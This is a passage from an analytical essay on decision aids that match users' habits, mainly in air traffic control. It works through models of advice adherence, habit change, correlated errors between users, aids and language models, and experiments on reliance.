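An aid can also recommend something between the user's habit and the best solution. Suppose its advice goes a fraction x of the way to the best solution, and that going all the way brings an improvement of 1. Near an optimum, the loss often grows roughly with the square of the distance from it, so the improvement is about 2x − x². Going halfway then brings about three quarters of the benefit.

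Suppose also that the acceptance rate is 0.76 − 0.2x, so that people accept 76% of replays and 56% of fully optimal advice. These numbers are illustrative, though MUFASA found a drop of about this size between controllers' acceptance of their own solutions and of their colleagues'. The table compares this case with one where acceptance falls three times as steeply.

| How far the advice goes (x) | Expected gain if acceptance is 0.76 − 0.2x | Expected gain if acceptance is 0.76 − 0.6x |
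|---|---|---|
| 0 (replay) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.311 | 0.267 |
| 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.345 |
| 0.84 | 0.577 | 0.249 |
| 1 (fully optimal) | 0.560 | 0.160 |

When acceptance falls slowly, the best x is about 0.84, which yields 0.577 compared with 0.56 for fully optimal advice, so compromise adds little. When acceptance falls steeply, the best x is about 0.50, which yields 0.345 compared with 0.16, so compromise more than doubles the gain. Let b be the slope and p the acceptance of fully optimal advice. When b is small, compromise adds roughly b²/(4p), so a gentle slope makes very little difference.

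The result also depends on how the improvement grows. If it grows linearly, so that going halfway brings only half the benefit, the designer should not compromise at all in the first case. In the second case, the best x rises to 0.63 and yields 0.241.

Some choices have no useful halfway point. In the right-angle crossing, aircraft A could turn 10 degrees right to pass behind B or 10 degrees left to pass in front. Flying straight on is halfway between the two and ends in a collision. Compromise makes sense for quantities such as the separation margin, but not for which aircraft goes first.

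Nobody has measured the slope for air traffic controllers, because the trials didn't score the advice. It might not run in the expected direction, since the Italian controllers in the 68-degree conflict responded better to optimised advice than to personal advice. A designer could estimate the slope with fairly little effort by showing users advice at several distances from their habits and recording what they accept.

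Saved effort can change the comparison. Suppose each accepted advisory also saves the user effort worth s, on the scale where the full improvement is worth 1. A replay is worth 0.76s, and fully optimal advice is worth 0.56(1 + s) in the first case, so the replay is better only if s is more than 2.8. In the second case, the threshold is about 0.27. This argument for replays is stronger than it may look, because s is large whenever the full improvement is small. In the right-angle crossing, turning both aircraft saved half a mile, or about four seconds of flying, over sending one behind the other, so a busy controller might reasonably prefer the quicker decision.

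People can also adopt advice partially instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. In the data behind *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), people changed their answers after receiving advice only about half the time, so the paper's model first predicts whether someone will change an answer and then by how much. If users blend advice with their own view, compromising can move the advice in the wrong direction. The formula in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) has the adviser overshoot the target to offset the user's prior opinion. Suppose a controller wants 8 miles of separation, the aid's target is 6, and the controller will split the difference. The aid would have to recommend 4 miles, which is below the legal minimum. A controller who followed that advice exactly would cause a loss of separation, so overshooting is a bad idea wherever someone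 might take the advice literally.

### When one decision leads to another

So far each decision has stood alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, consider users who make a series of decisions and follow only some of the advice. They call the user's way of deciding in every situation a policy. The policy that the user actually carries out is a mixture:

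policy carried out = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × user's own policy

Here θ is the adherence level, the probability that the user follows the advice at any given step.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a small example of how the best action can be bad advice. A user first chooses between two routes. The usual route brings nothing in the next period and a reward of 1 in every period after that. The unfamiliar route brings a reward of 0.1 in the next period but then requires a second decision. The right choice leads to the same reward of 1 per period, while the wrong choice, which the user would make out of habit, leads to a loss of 1 per period forever. This habit normally does no harm, because the user never takes the unfamiliar route. They suggest thinking of that route as a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing.

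If rewards lose half their value with each period of delay, the usual route is worth 0.5, and the unfamiliar route followed by the right choice is worth 0.55. An aid that assumes the user will always follow its advice will recommend the unfamiliar route.

Now suppose the user follows each piece of advice half the time. When the user ignores the first piece, they stay on the usual route and get 0.5. When they follow it, they take the unfamiliar route and collect the small early reward, worth 0.05 after the delay. They are then equally likely to choose right or wrong, so the later rewards cancel out on average. The average of 0.5 and 0.05 is 0.275, a little over half of what the user would have got with no aid.

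| Adherence | Average return from recommending the unfamiliar route |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 |
| 25% | 0.325 |
| 50% | 0.275 |
| 75% | 0.350 |
| 90% | 0.455 |
| 100% | 0.550 |

The break-even point in the return formula is 95% adherence. Below that, the aid should recommend the user's own habit, even though a better option exists. The instructors applied similar logic when they failed AI agents for relying on a second instruction to keep aircraft apart.

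Whether or not users like it, familiar advice has the advantage of keeping them in situations they can handle without further help. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level θ strictly between 0% and 100%, there are problems in which advice that would be optimal if always followed leaves the user arbitrarily worse off than no advice. They also prove that the best advice is the same whether users deviate at random or at the worst possible moments, provided that adherence never drops below θ.

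Those are worst cases, and the losses in their simulations are smaller. In one, an aid advises on when to repair a machine, and the user's habit is never to repair it. An aid that assumes full adherence loses up to 13.3% of the achievable return, but loses nothing once adherence reaches 88%. If the user's habit is instead to repair the machine when it breaks down, the loss is at most 4%, and no more than about 0.5% when adherence is above 35%. The loss from ignoring adherence therefore depends a lot on how bad the user's habits are in the situations the advice leads to.

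Optimal advice still gives the best result in two cases. The first is when adherence is close enough to 100%, though how close it must be varies between problems. The second is when the decisions are independent, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients, and the adherence rate θ is the same for all advice. In that case, partial adherence reduces the benefit of every recommendation by the same proportion, so the best one remains the best. Compromise gave a better result in the earlier example only because acceptance depended on what the aid recommended.

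Deviating from the advice can also help the user. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet change the example so that the user's habitual second choice is better than the one the aid recommends. A user who follows the advice half the time then gets a return of 0.775, compared with 0.55 for one who always follows it. But a designer can't count on this, because it happens only when the aid is wrong where the user happens to be right.

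### Choosing advice by what the user will do

Later researchers dropped the assumption that people are equally likely to follow any advice. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri's *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning* gives the rule that an aid should recommend something other than the best action when the gain from extra acceptance outweighs the loss of quality. Suppose the best action improves on the user's habit by 10 and 40% of users would accept it, while a simpler action improves on the habit by 8 and 60% would accept it. The expected gains are 4.0 and 4.8, so the simpler action is the better advice.

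Their theorem also assumes that people are at least as likely to accept better recommendations as worse ones. If that were true, the best action would also be the one people were most likely to accept, so the aid would never have a reason to recommend anything else. The rule doesn't need this assumption and is only interesting when the assumption is false.

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets adherence vary with both the situation and the recommended action, and lets the aid say nothing. The paper proves that higher adherence never lowers the best result the aid can achieve. This holds only if the aid adjusts its advice to the adherence level, since in the two-route example raising adherence from 0% to 50% made the result worse. The model can also subtract a fixed penalty for each piece of advice. The aid then advises only when advising now, and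 advising well afterwards, would beat leaving the user alone by at least the penalty.

Their model also treats rejection differently from the formula at the start of this section. A user who rejects a recommended action always does something else, even if that action was the user's own habit. A replay could then do harm, because some users would abandon a good solution just because the aid suggested it. This possibility matters in practice, since MUFASA's controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions.

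When people's alternatives to the advice differ in quality, a decision aid needs to account for what they do instead, as well as how often they comply. Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, designed an algorithm that learns from past responses which advice leads to the best actions, including those people take when they ignore it. In a simulated car-following task with made-up driver responses, it beat an algorithm that ignored compliance. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) applies a similar idea to hepatitis C treatment. According to the paper, rules that assume perfect adherence may allocate treatments badly, so it uses each patient's predicted adherence instead.

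An aid can also save its unfamiliar advice for decisions where the choice makes a large difference. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri analysed a game in which people drove an electric car along a route and chose where to charge it. The gap between the best and worst choices was 87 minutes at the start but only 6 minutes in one situation near the destination, so advice that matched the driver's style could lose much more time at the start.

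### Advisers fitted to an expert's weak areas

If a record of someone's past decisions also includes the right answers, a designer can use it to find where the person tends to be wrong and build an adviser that is good at those cases, instead of one that imitates the person. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) develops such advisers for experts who make a judgement before hearing from the machine. Because the expert has already made a judgement, advice can improve it only by contradicting it, and agreement saves the expert no work.

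Their formula for the expected loss has three parts: the loss if the expert accepts the advice, the loss if the expert rejects it, each weighted by its probability, and a cost α for the time it takes to deal with a disagreement. For yes-or-no decisions in which both kinds of error are equally bad, this reduces to a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the expert accepts the contradicting advice and q the chance that the advice is right. The adviser should speak up only if

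p × (2q − 1) > α

For example, suppose α is 0.1, so that ten disagreements are as bad as one wrong decision, and the expert accepts 30% of contradicting advice. Advice that is right 70% of the time is worth giving, because 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.12, which is more than α. If the advice is right 60% of the time, the result is 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.06, which is too low to justify giving it.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested the idea on data about heart disease, loans and staff turnover, using simulated experts. One simulated doctor diagnosed men correctly 90% of the time and women only 60% of the time, but was 97.5% confident about both. This doctor badly needed advice about women but was unlikely to take it. The adviser fitted to this doctor disagreed less often, but with more accurate and more confident advice, and it corrected more decisions than an adviser trained only for accuracy.

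In another heart disease simulation, the expert was right 83% of the time and a standard model 78%. Advice from the standard model made results worse, even when disagreements carried no penalty. A fitted adviser built from the same kind of model improved results or left them no worse. An adviser can therefore be less accurate than its user overall and still be useful, if it is right where the user is wrong. A conformal aid also copies the user's weak areas, so it can help little there.

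These results come from programs that imitate experts, and real experts may respond differently. But *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) supports selective advice with over 50,000 predictions by real people. Those who received advice in only about a third of cases predicted more accurately than those who received it every time. Their predictions also kept features of human judgement that constant advice almost erased.

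Fitting an adviser to a user's weak areas requires knowing the right answers. Hospitals can often find out later whether a patient had heart disease, but the right-angle crossing has no such record, because the best solution depends on how much weight the designer gives each extra instruction. In air traffic control, the approach would suit safety problems, such as conflicts that a particular controller tends to notice late, better than matters of style.

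### What happens to the user's habits

All of these calculations treat the user's habits as fixed. Advice may change them, and the charge of entrenchment depends on how.

In this example, the user's habit starts at 0 and the best solution is at 1. Each accepted advisory moves the habit a tenth of the way towards the aid's recommendation, while a rejected one leaves it unchanged. The probability of acceptance is 0.76 when the advice matches the current habit and falls with the distance between them, at the same two rates as before. These numbers are also illustrative.

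Accepting a replay doesn't change the user's habit, because the replay recommends what the user already does. Advice one step ahead of the habit shifts it a little, and the next recommendation can start from there.

| Advice | Advisories until the habit is halfway to the best solution, if acceptance falls slowly | The same, if acceptance falls steeply |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Never | Never |
| Always 0.1 ahead of the habit | 68 | 72 |
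| Always the best solution | 12 | 24 |

Small steps change a habit slowly, even for users who at first reject the best solution five times out of six. When these users do accept it, their habit moves a tenth of the distance to it, and that distance is large. The fastest method in the steep case is to give advice about 0.63 ahead of the habit until the remaining gap is smaller than that, which takes 21 advisories. This assumes that people learn more from advice that is further from what they know. If they treat a strange solution as a one-off and learn nothing from it, small steps could easily be faster.

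A habit that stays the same with the aid might have stayed the same without it, so the aid hasn't necessarily entrenched it. But replays can slow learning by taking away practice. Suppose controllers close 1% of the remaining gap to the best solution each time they work out a conflict themselves, and learn nothing when they accept a replay. Without the aid, they get halfway in 69 decisions. With an aid whose replays they accept 76% of the time, it takes about 290.

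Replays can even create habits. Suppose a controller has no settled preference and turns left half the time, but the aid always recommends left because the controller did so last month. If the controller accepts 76% of this advice and otherwise chooses as before, left turns rise to 88%. A personal model retrained on these decisions would learn a strong preference for left turns that the aid itself had produced. Westin similarly notes that people may change how they solve problems in response to an aid that is adapting to them.

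The electric car game gives some evidence on whether accepted advice changes habits. Its 490 players played two rounds without advice, three with it, and two more without it. Some got precise advice, such as to stop and charge to 45%, and others got broad advice, such as to charge enough for this segment and the next. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri counted a decision as compliant if it was at most five minutes slower than the best one.

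With advice, 82% of decisions were compliant in the precise group and 51% in the broad group. In the next round, on a familiar map without advice, the figures were 52% and 68%. When the traffic also changed, they were 47% and 61%. The group that followed the advice more closely thus seems to have learned less from it. In the model's terms, an accepted advisory may move habits much less than a tenth of the way if the user can follow it without understanding it. This is a concern for familiar advice, which is probably the easiest kind to follow without thinking.

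### Starting with familiar advice and shifting gradually

Westin proposes that an aid match its users first and improve their methods later, to try to get the benefits of both kinds of advice. Westin expects acceptance to be most at risk when people first use an aid, and trust and perceived reliability to matter more after long use. Westin suggests that the matching could take place during training.

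In the model above, the matching period only adds a delay, because replays don't improve solutions or change habits. The proposal can therefore work only if replays make users more willing to accept later advice. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) includes such an effect in its model of health advice for construction workers, where the chance that a worker follows a recommendation equals the worker's current trust.

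If a period of replays turns the steep fall in acceptance into the slow one, acceptance of the best solution rises from 16% to 56%. Ignoring changes of habit, an aid that gives N advisories, the first k of them replays, would then gain 0.56 × (N − k) in total, compared with 0.16 × N for recommending the best solution from the start. Matching first is better if replays make up less than about 71% of the advisories. It also beats the best fixed compromise, which gains 0.345 per advisory, if replays make up less than about 38%.

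These limits are generous, but they depend entirely on the assumed rise in acceptance. If the replays have no lasting effect on trust, each one wastes a chance to offer a better solution. If acceptance falls only slowly, there is little to gain by raising it. There is less time for replays if the goal is to change the user's habits. The best solution moves the habit halfway in 24 advisories if acceptance falls steeply and in 12 if it falls slowly, so the replays must work within 12 advisories to get there sooner.

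Trust may not carry over so neatly, because users who have come to trust an aid for agreeing with them may stop trusting it when it disagrees. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri cite a finding by Bansal and colleagues that updating an AI model can worsen people's performance because it no longer behaves as they have learned to expect. A gradual shift is a long series of such updates, though small ones may be easier to get used to.

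Acceptance may also fall for reasons unrelated to trust. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that advised a simulated user with an anchoring bias, a tendency to stick too closely to a starting point. Acceptance rose over the first five interactions as the assistant inferred the bias, then fell after about ten, probably because the assistant was running out of suggestions the user would accept. A designer who saw acceptance fall during a gradual shift might wrongly conclude that the aid was moving too fast.

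The aid could also start with advice that goes halfway to the best solution, rather than with replays. In the steep case, halfway advice gains 0.345 from the first day and starts to change the user's habits. Starting with pure replays would be better only if they built trust much faster than halfway advice does.

Westin suggested the gradual shift as an idea for future research, and there seems to be no long-term trial of it. Neither MUFASA nor MAHALO moved its advice gradually from one kind to another. A proper test would need one group that received the better advice from the start, to show whether the matching period helped, and another that received only familiar advice, to show whether any improvement came just from practice.

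## Which errors a copy of the user removes and which it repeats

A replay repeats one past decision, so on average it does no better than the user. A model fitted to many past decisions can do better, because it averages out the errors the user made when tired or distracted. How much better depends on the kinds of error the user makes.

Suppose the best turn in some conflict is 20 degrees, but controllers turn the aircraft by 22 on average, perhaps because they all learned the same cautious rule. This 2-degree error is a bias shared by the profession. Controllers also have personal biases. One averages 24 degrees and another 20, which are 2 degrees above and below the professional average. Each controller's turns also vary from one occasion to the next, and this noise has a standard deviation of 3 degrees.

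If we score each turn by its squared error, the average score is the sum of three parts. In this illustrative example, they are 4 for the shared bias, 4 for personal bias and 9 for noise.

| Source of the turn | Shared bias | Personal bias | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, unaided | 4 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| Replay of one past decision | 4 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| Personal model, from six past decisions | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
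| Personal model, from very many decisions | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Group model, from very many users | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Optimised model | 0 | 0 | 0 | Error of its objective |

A replay keeps all the noise because it contains whatever happened to affect the user on the day of the recording. Averaging six decisions divides the noise by six. MAHALO's personal models had six solutions per conflict, so they could reduce the noise by about that much.

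The totals are averages over all controllers. For the controller who averages 24 degrees, the two biases add up to 4 degrees, and a personal model scores 16. For the one who averages 20, the biases cancel, and a personal model scores 0. A group model scores 4 for this second controller, which is better than the 9 the controller scores unaided. The personal model is therefore better for this controller, even though the group model is better on average.

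An optimised model has none of the users' errors, but its objective may be wrong. If the objective favours a turn that is 3 degrees off, the model scores 9, which is worse than a good personal model. If the turn is more than about 4.1 degrees off, controllers would do better with no aid. The Swedish trial's "optimised" advice, which aimed for more than 10 miles of separation, may have had a wrong objective.

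All of this assumes that there is a right answer. The right-angle crossing has no agreed answer, so a controller who always turns both aircraft may have a preference rather than a bias. It also assumes that answers can be averaged. If some controllers send an aircraft in front of the other and some send it behind, a group model has to pick the more popular option, and it will be wrong whenever the majority is wrong.

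### Models that judged better than the experts they copied

Psychologists tested copies of experts long before anyone proposed them for air traffic control. In 1965 Cronbach and Gleser predicted roughly what the table shows. A model of one judge would remove fluctuations in attention and standards. A model of several judges would also remove their idiosyncrasies, but keep any misconception they shared.

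Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether the models were better than the clinicians they copied at a hard diagnostic problem. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used 11 personality test scores per patient to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted the weighted sum of those scores that best predicted the clinician's own ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses. Even so, 86% of the models predicted the diagnoses better than the clinicians they copied. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, 72% still did.

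Validity here means the correlation between the ratings and the actual diagnoses. It breaks down as follows:

validity of the judge = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and Rs is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's diagnoses. G is the correlation between those two sums, so it measures how good the judge's weights are. C measures valid knowledge that no weighted sum captures, such as an informative combination of scores. A model of the judge is perfectly consistent but loses that knowledge, so its validity is G × Re.

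For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's validity was therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Inconsistency reduced the clinician's validity to 0.24, and extra knowledge raised it to about 0.29. A copy of an expert removes the inconsistency but also loses the extra knowledge, so it can do worse than the expert. In one of the seven hospital samples, the typical clinician's validity was 0.20 and the typical model's was 0.13.

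| Source of the diagnosis | Clinicians' errors that remain | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Typical clinician | Shared bias, personal bias, noise | 0.28 |
| Model of the typical clinician | Shared bias, personal bias | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | Mainly shared bias | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | Mainly shared bias | 0.33 |
| Formula based on outcomes | None | 0.44 |

Modelling the clinicians' average judgment didn't help, because averaging 29 people had already removed most of the noise. The largest improvement in the table is from the pooled clinicians to the formula, which added three of the test scores and subtracted two others. On this task, the errors the clinicians shared seem to have reduced accuracy more than either their noise or their idiosyncrasies, and no copy of a clinician could have removed those shared errors.

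The copies may have done well for reasons other than capturing the experts' wisdom. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared them with models that gave each factor a random weight in the right direction. In one study, graduate students predicted other students' grades with a validity of 0.33. Copies of these judges reached 0.50, random weights 0.51, and equal weights 0.60. Equal weights beat the copies in all five studies that Dawes compared.

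This is a problem for personal models, because the weights that made one judge different from another added little or nothing. The experts were useful because they knew which factors mattered and in which direction. A designer who cared only about accuracy could ask controllers what to look at and ignore how each of them balances it. However, in Dawes's tasks, a higher score on each factor was always a better (or always a worse) sign. Choosing which aircraft goes first is not much like that, so equal weights may do less well in an air traffic conflict.

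Later reviews confirm that copies usually beat the people they copy, though not by much when those people are skilled. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, covered 259 task settings from 78 papers and found an average validity of 0.64 for the models and 0.55 for the judges. The advantage was smaller when judges had more expertise or a chance to learn the task. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies that gave judges feedback. The model did better in 42 of their 52 tasks, and the average gain across all tasks was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, but this difference was not consistent after they corrected for measurement error, and they found no clear evidence that expertise matters. The models had no advantage in four weather forecasting tasks.

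An experienced controller is probably more like the weather forecasters than the students. The controllers in the Swedish experiment were inconsistent about turning left or right, but if both turns work equally well, a model that always turns left removes variation without removing any error. Personal models would help more with variation that makes decisions worse, such as acting too late on a busy day.

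### How far this answers the charge that a copy adds nothing

Research on experts shows that a copy of the user can outperform the user by being more consistent. One objection listed by Kirwan and Flynn, that automation offers no advantage if its solutions come from controllers, is therefore too strong. But consistency is the only improvement a copy offers, so a user who is already consistent will gain little from it.

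The formula for expected gain from the previous section shows how often users must accept a model's advice for it to beat the personal model. With the illustrative errors, an accepted turn removes 9 points of squared error if it comes from the personal model, 13 if it comes from the group model, and 17 if it comes from an optimised model with a perfect objective. If users accept 76% of the personal model's advice, the group model gives a larger expected gain when they accept more than about 53% of its advice, and the optimised model does when they accept more than about 40%.

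These figures assume that acceptance doesn't depend on how far off the user is on the day, which is unlikely. A personal model is only useful when it differs from what the user is about to do, which is also when its advice looks least familiar. If a controller accepts the model's turn only when it is within 3 degrees of the turn he or she has in mind, the controller will accept 68% of the advice. That rate looks good, but the rejected 32% would have corrected the large slips, which account for 80% of the squared noise. The average score therefore falls only from 17 to about 15.2, instead of to 8.

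So an aid can have a high acceptance rate while correcting very little. It removes noise only if users accept its advice when they would otherwise have done something uncharacteristic, and the overall acceptance rate doesn't measure that. A designer could check by comparing the size of the changes users accept with the size of those they refuse.

### The chance that user and aid miss the same thing

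An aid may also serve as a check on its user, for example by warning of a conflict that the controller has overlooked. What matters then is how often both of them miss it. If the user misses a fraction p of conflicts and the aid misses a fraction q,

chance that both miss = p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here ρ is the correlation between the user's misses and the aid's. It is 0 if the aid is equally likely to miss a conflict whether or not the user misses it, and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The table uses a miss rate of 5% for both.

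| Correlation | Conflicts that both miss, per 10,000 | Share of the user's misses that the aid also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 144 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 263 | 53% |
| 1 | 500 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the two together miss about 2.6% of conflicts, more than ten times as many as if they were independent. The aid looks excellent by itself, since it catches 95% of all conflicts, but it fails in just over half of the cases where the controller needs it. An independent aid that missed *half* of all conflicts would do slightly better as a check, because both would then miss only 2.5%. (It would be a miserable aid in other respects.)

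A correlation this high can arise without the aid and the user influencing each other. Suppose 10% of conflicts involve traffic behind the crossing point, and a controller misses half of these but no others, for an overall miss rate of 5%. An aid that learned the same blind spot from the controller's past choices will also miss half of them. Even if their misses within this group are independent, they will both miss the same quarter of it, or 2.5% of all conflicts, which gives a correlation of 0.47.

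Conformal aids therefore tend to raise the correlation because they learn the user's biases, though with enough data they don't learn the user's noise. If a controller normally checks the traffic behind the crossing point but forgets once, a model of that controller's habits could well flag the omission. Such a model is a reasonable check on slips but a poor one on habitual errors. A group model should be somewhat better because it also lacks the controller's personal blind spots, but it will share any that are common in the profession.

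Correlated errors also reduce what a user can learn from agreement. Suppose the user and the aid each choose correctly between two options 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. With a correlation of 0.5, that falls to 86%, and with a perfect copy it is 80%, no better than the user's accuracy alone. The advice looks the same in each case, so the user can't tell from it how much reassurance to take.

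*A Bayesian Framework for Human AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for treating an AI system's recommendation as independent of what one already knows, even though the two share evidence. Experts may do this. A working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists did not account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's predictions. The radiologists also gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, so people can neglect the correlation without trusting the AI too much overall.

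### Programs, people and AI models that fail together

Two judges can work separately and still make correlated errors. Software engineers found this when they tried to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a small missile-defence program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. They then ran every version on a million random test cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more versions failed together. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 127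 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, but the results can differ in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. Anyone with a similar education could plausibly make these mistakes, which appeared at both universities. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce such shared faults.

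Advocates of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The experiment tested only whether failures were independent, using one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. It doesn't show that several versions are useless, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton which found that they can still improve reliability when their failures are correlated. A conformal aid can also help despite correlated failures. In the 5% example, a second judge with a correlation of 0.5 still nearly halves the misses. But the programmers worked separately, while a conformal aid learns directly from the user, so its failures should overlap with the user's even more than the programmers' failures did with each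 other's.

A machine that works differently from people can be a better check than another person. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked 145 people to identify objects in distorted photographs and had five image-recognition programs classify the same pictures. They estimated how strongly confidence in each possible answer was correlated. The figure was about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs, and only about 0.4 between a person and a program. (These are correlations in underlying confidence, not in misses, so they can't go straight into the formula above.)

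Because of this lower correlation, a person paired with a program could beat two people even when the program was less accurate than the person, as long as the gap in accuracy wasn't too wide. Steyvers and colleagues combined the answers with a statistical model instead of letting people decide how to use the advice, so real users might benefit less. Still, they conclude that AI advice should be accurate and as independent as possible from human judgement, which is close to the opposite of strategic conformance. They contrast this goal with building programs that imitate how people think.

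The low correlation came from image-recognition programs, and designers can't assume that every AI system will differ so much from its user or from other systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Pairs did so more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, and also if the individual models were more accurate. This suggests that improving two models can make them worse checks on each other relative to their accuracy, although having fewer errors may still make the improvement worthwhile.

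In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because weak models also had a vote and nobody knows for certain in advance which model will be best. But it shows that right answers from a few models are of little use in a vote if most of the group shares a misconception.

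Some pairs of AI models share far more errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined attempts at difficult science questions in which at least one of two models was wrong. Across four illustrative pairs, the share of these attempts in which both models gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. Someone who wants one model to check another can therefore measure this overlap and choose a pair that makes different mistakes. A designer could do the same for a decision aid and its user, given enough cases with known answers.

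### When a familiar aid makes faults easier to see

However, one advantage Kirwan and Flynn list is that controllers should notice more easily when a familiar aid goes wrong.

Suppose one advisory in a thousand comes from a malfunction, and a malfunction always produces something the controller would not have done. Suppose also that a working conformal aid departs from the controller's habits in 5% of its advisories, and a working optimised aid in 40%. The conformal aid then produces about 50 harmless surprises for each malfunction, and the optimised aid about 400. Controllers can plausibly look into surprises that make up 5% of advisories, but they will probably stop looking if surprises make up 40%.

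Engineers rely on the same principle. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two separately written programs ran side by side and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Comparing outputs works because programs without faults nearly always agree, but it fails when both programs contain the same fault.

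The argument holds for failures that make the aid behave out of character, such as a software fault that turns the wrong aircraft or a corrupted flight plan that leads to an absurd route. It doesn't hold for mistakes the aid learned from the user, since those look normal, or for some real malfunctions. For example, an aid working from an out-of-date radar position may recommend the controller's usual turn for traffic that has since moved, and the turn itself won't seem odd.

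Users must also know their own habits to spot a departure from them, but the Swedish controllers' stated preferences did not match what they had done.

Surprise at an aid's answer can also be misleading, because the user may be the one who is wrong. Dawes reports that a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using the formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it "made obvious errors". The formula had a validity of 0.44, and Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better. The staff could spot the formula's mistakes on patients they would have judged correctly, but they could not spot their own mistakes in the same way. People who judge an aid by the errors they can see will therefore tend to prefer one that makes the same errors they do.

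Designers can get some of both benefits by checking the advice with a separate method. Agent Mallard, for example, takes its solutions from controllers' strategies but tests each one in simulation. The advice can look familiar, while the test depends on how aircraft move rather than on what controllers usually do. The test can still repeat controllers' mistakes if the simulation uses the same wrong data or leaves out the same hazard, so its designers would need to try it on conflicts that controllers are known to have missed.

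## Laboratory experiments on agreement, reliance and the timing of advice

When an aid agrees with its user, how reassured the user should be depends on how much their errors overlap, which the user usually can't see. Experimenters have measured how reassured people actually are. They have also tried making advice easier to accept, and withholding it until the user has reached a conclusion.

### Agreement in place of a track record

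Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied how people rely on a decision aid when nobody tells them how accurate it is. Many users lack this feedback. For example, an air traffic controller who turns an aircraft early never finds out how close it would have come to another aircraft, and a college never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

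In the first experiment, 301 people recruited online predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each of 30 predictions, they gave an answer, saw a model's answer, and then gave a final answer. They never learned which answers were right.

The first 20 cases were ones on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and mostly agreed. The popular answer was right in 14 of them. Lu and Yin wrote the answers of three "models" by hand so that one matched the popular answer in 100% of these cases, one in 70% and one in 40%. Each model was right in 14 cases, but not the same 14.

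| Model's agreement with the popular answer | Both right | Both wrong | Only the model right | Only the popular answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 40% | 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

All three groups then received identical advice on ten harder cases. People who had seen more agreement followed the advice more. After a disagreement, the 100% group switched to the model's answer more often than the 40% group did, by about half a standard deviation. They also rated their model as more accurate, competent and reliable, although all three models were equally accurate.

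The extra reliance extended to wrong advice. When the model made a mistake in the later cases, people's final answers matched the mistake significantly more often if the model had agreed with them earlier. However, the model was wrong in only three of the ten cases, so this result depends on very few questions.

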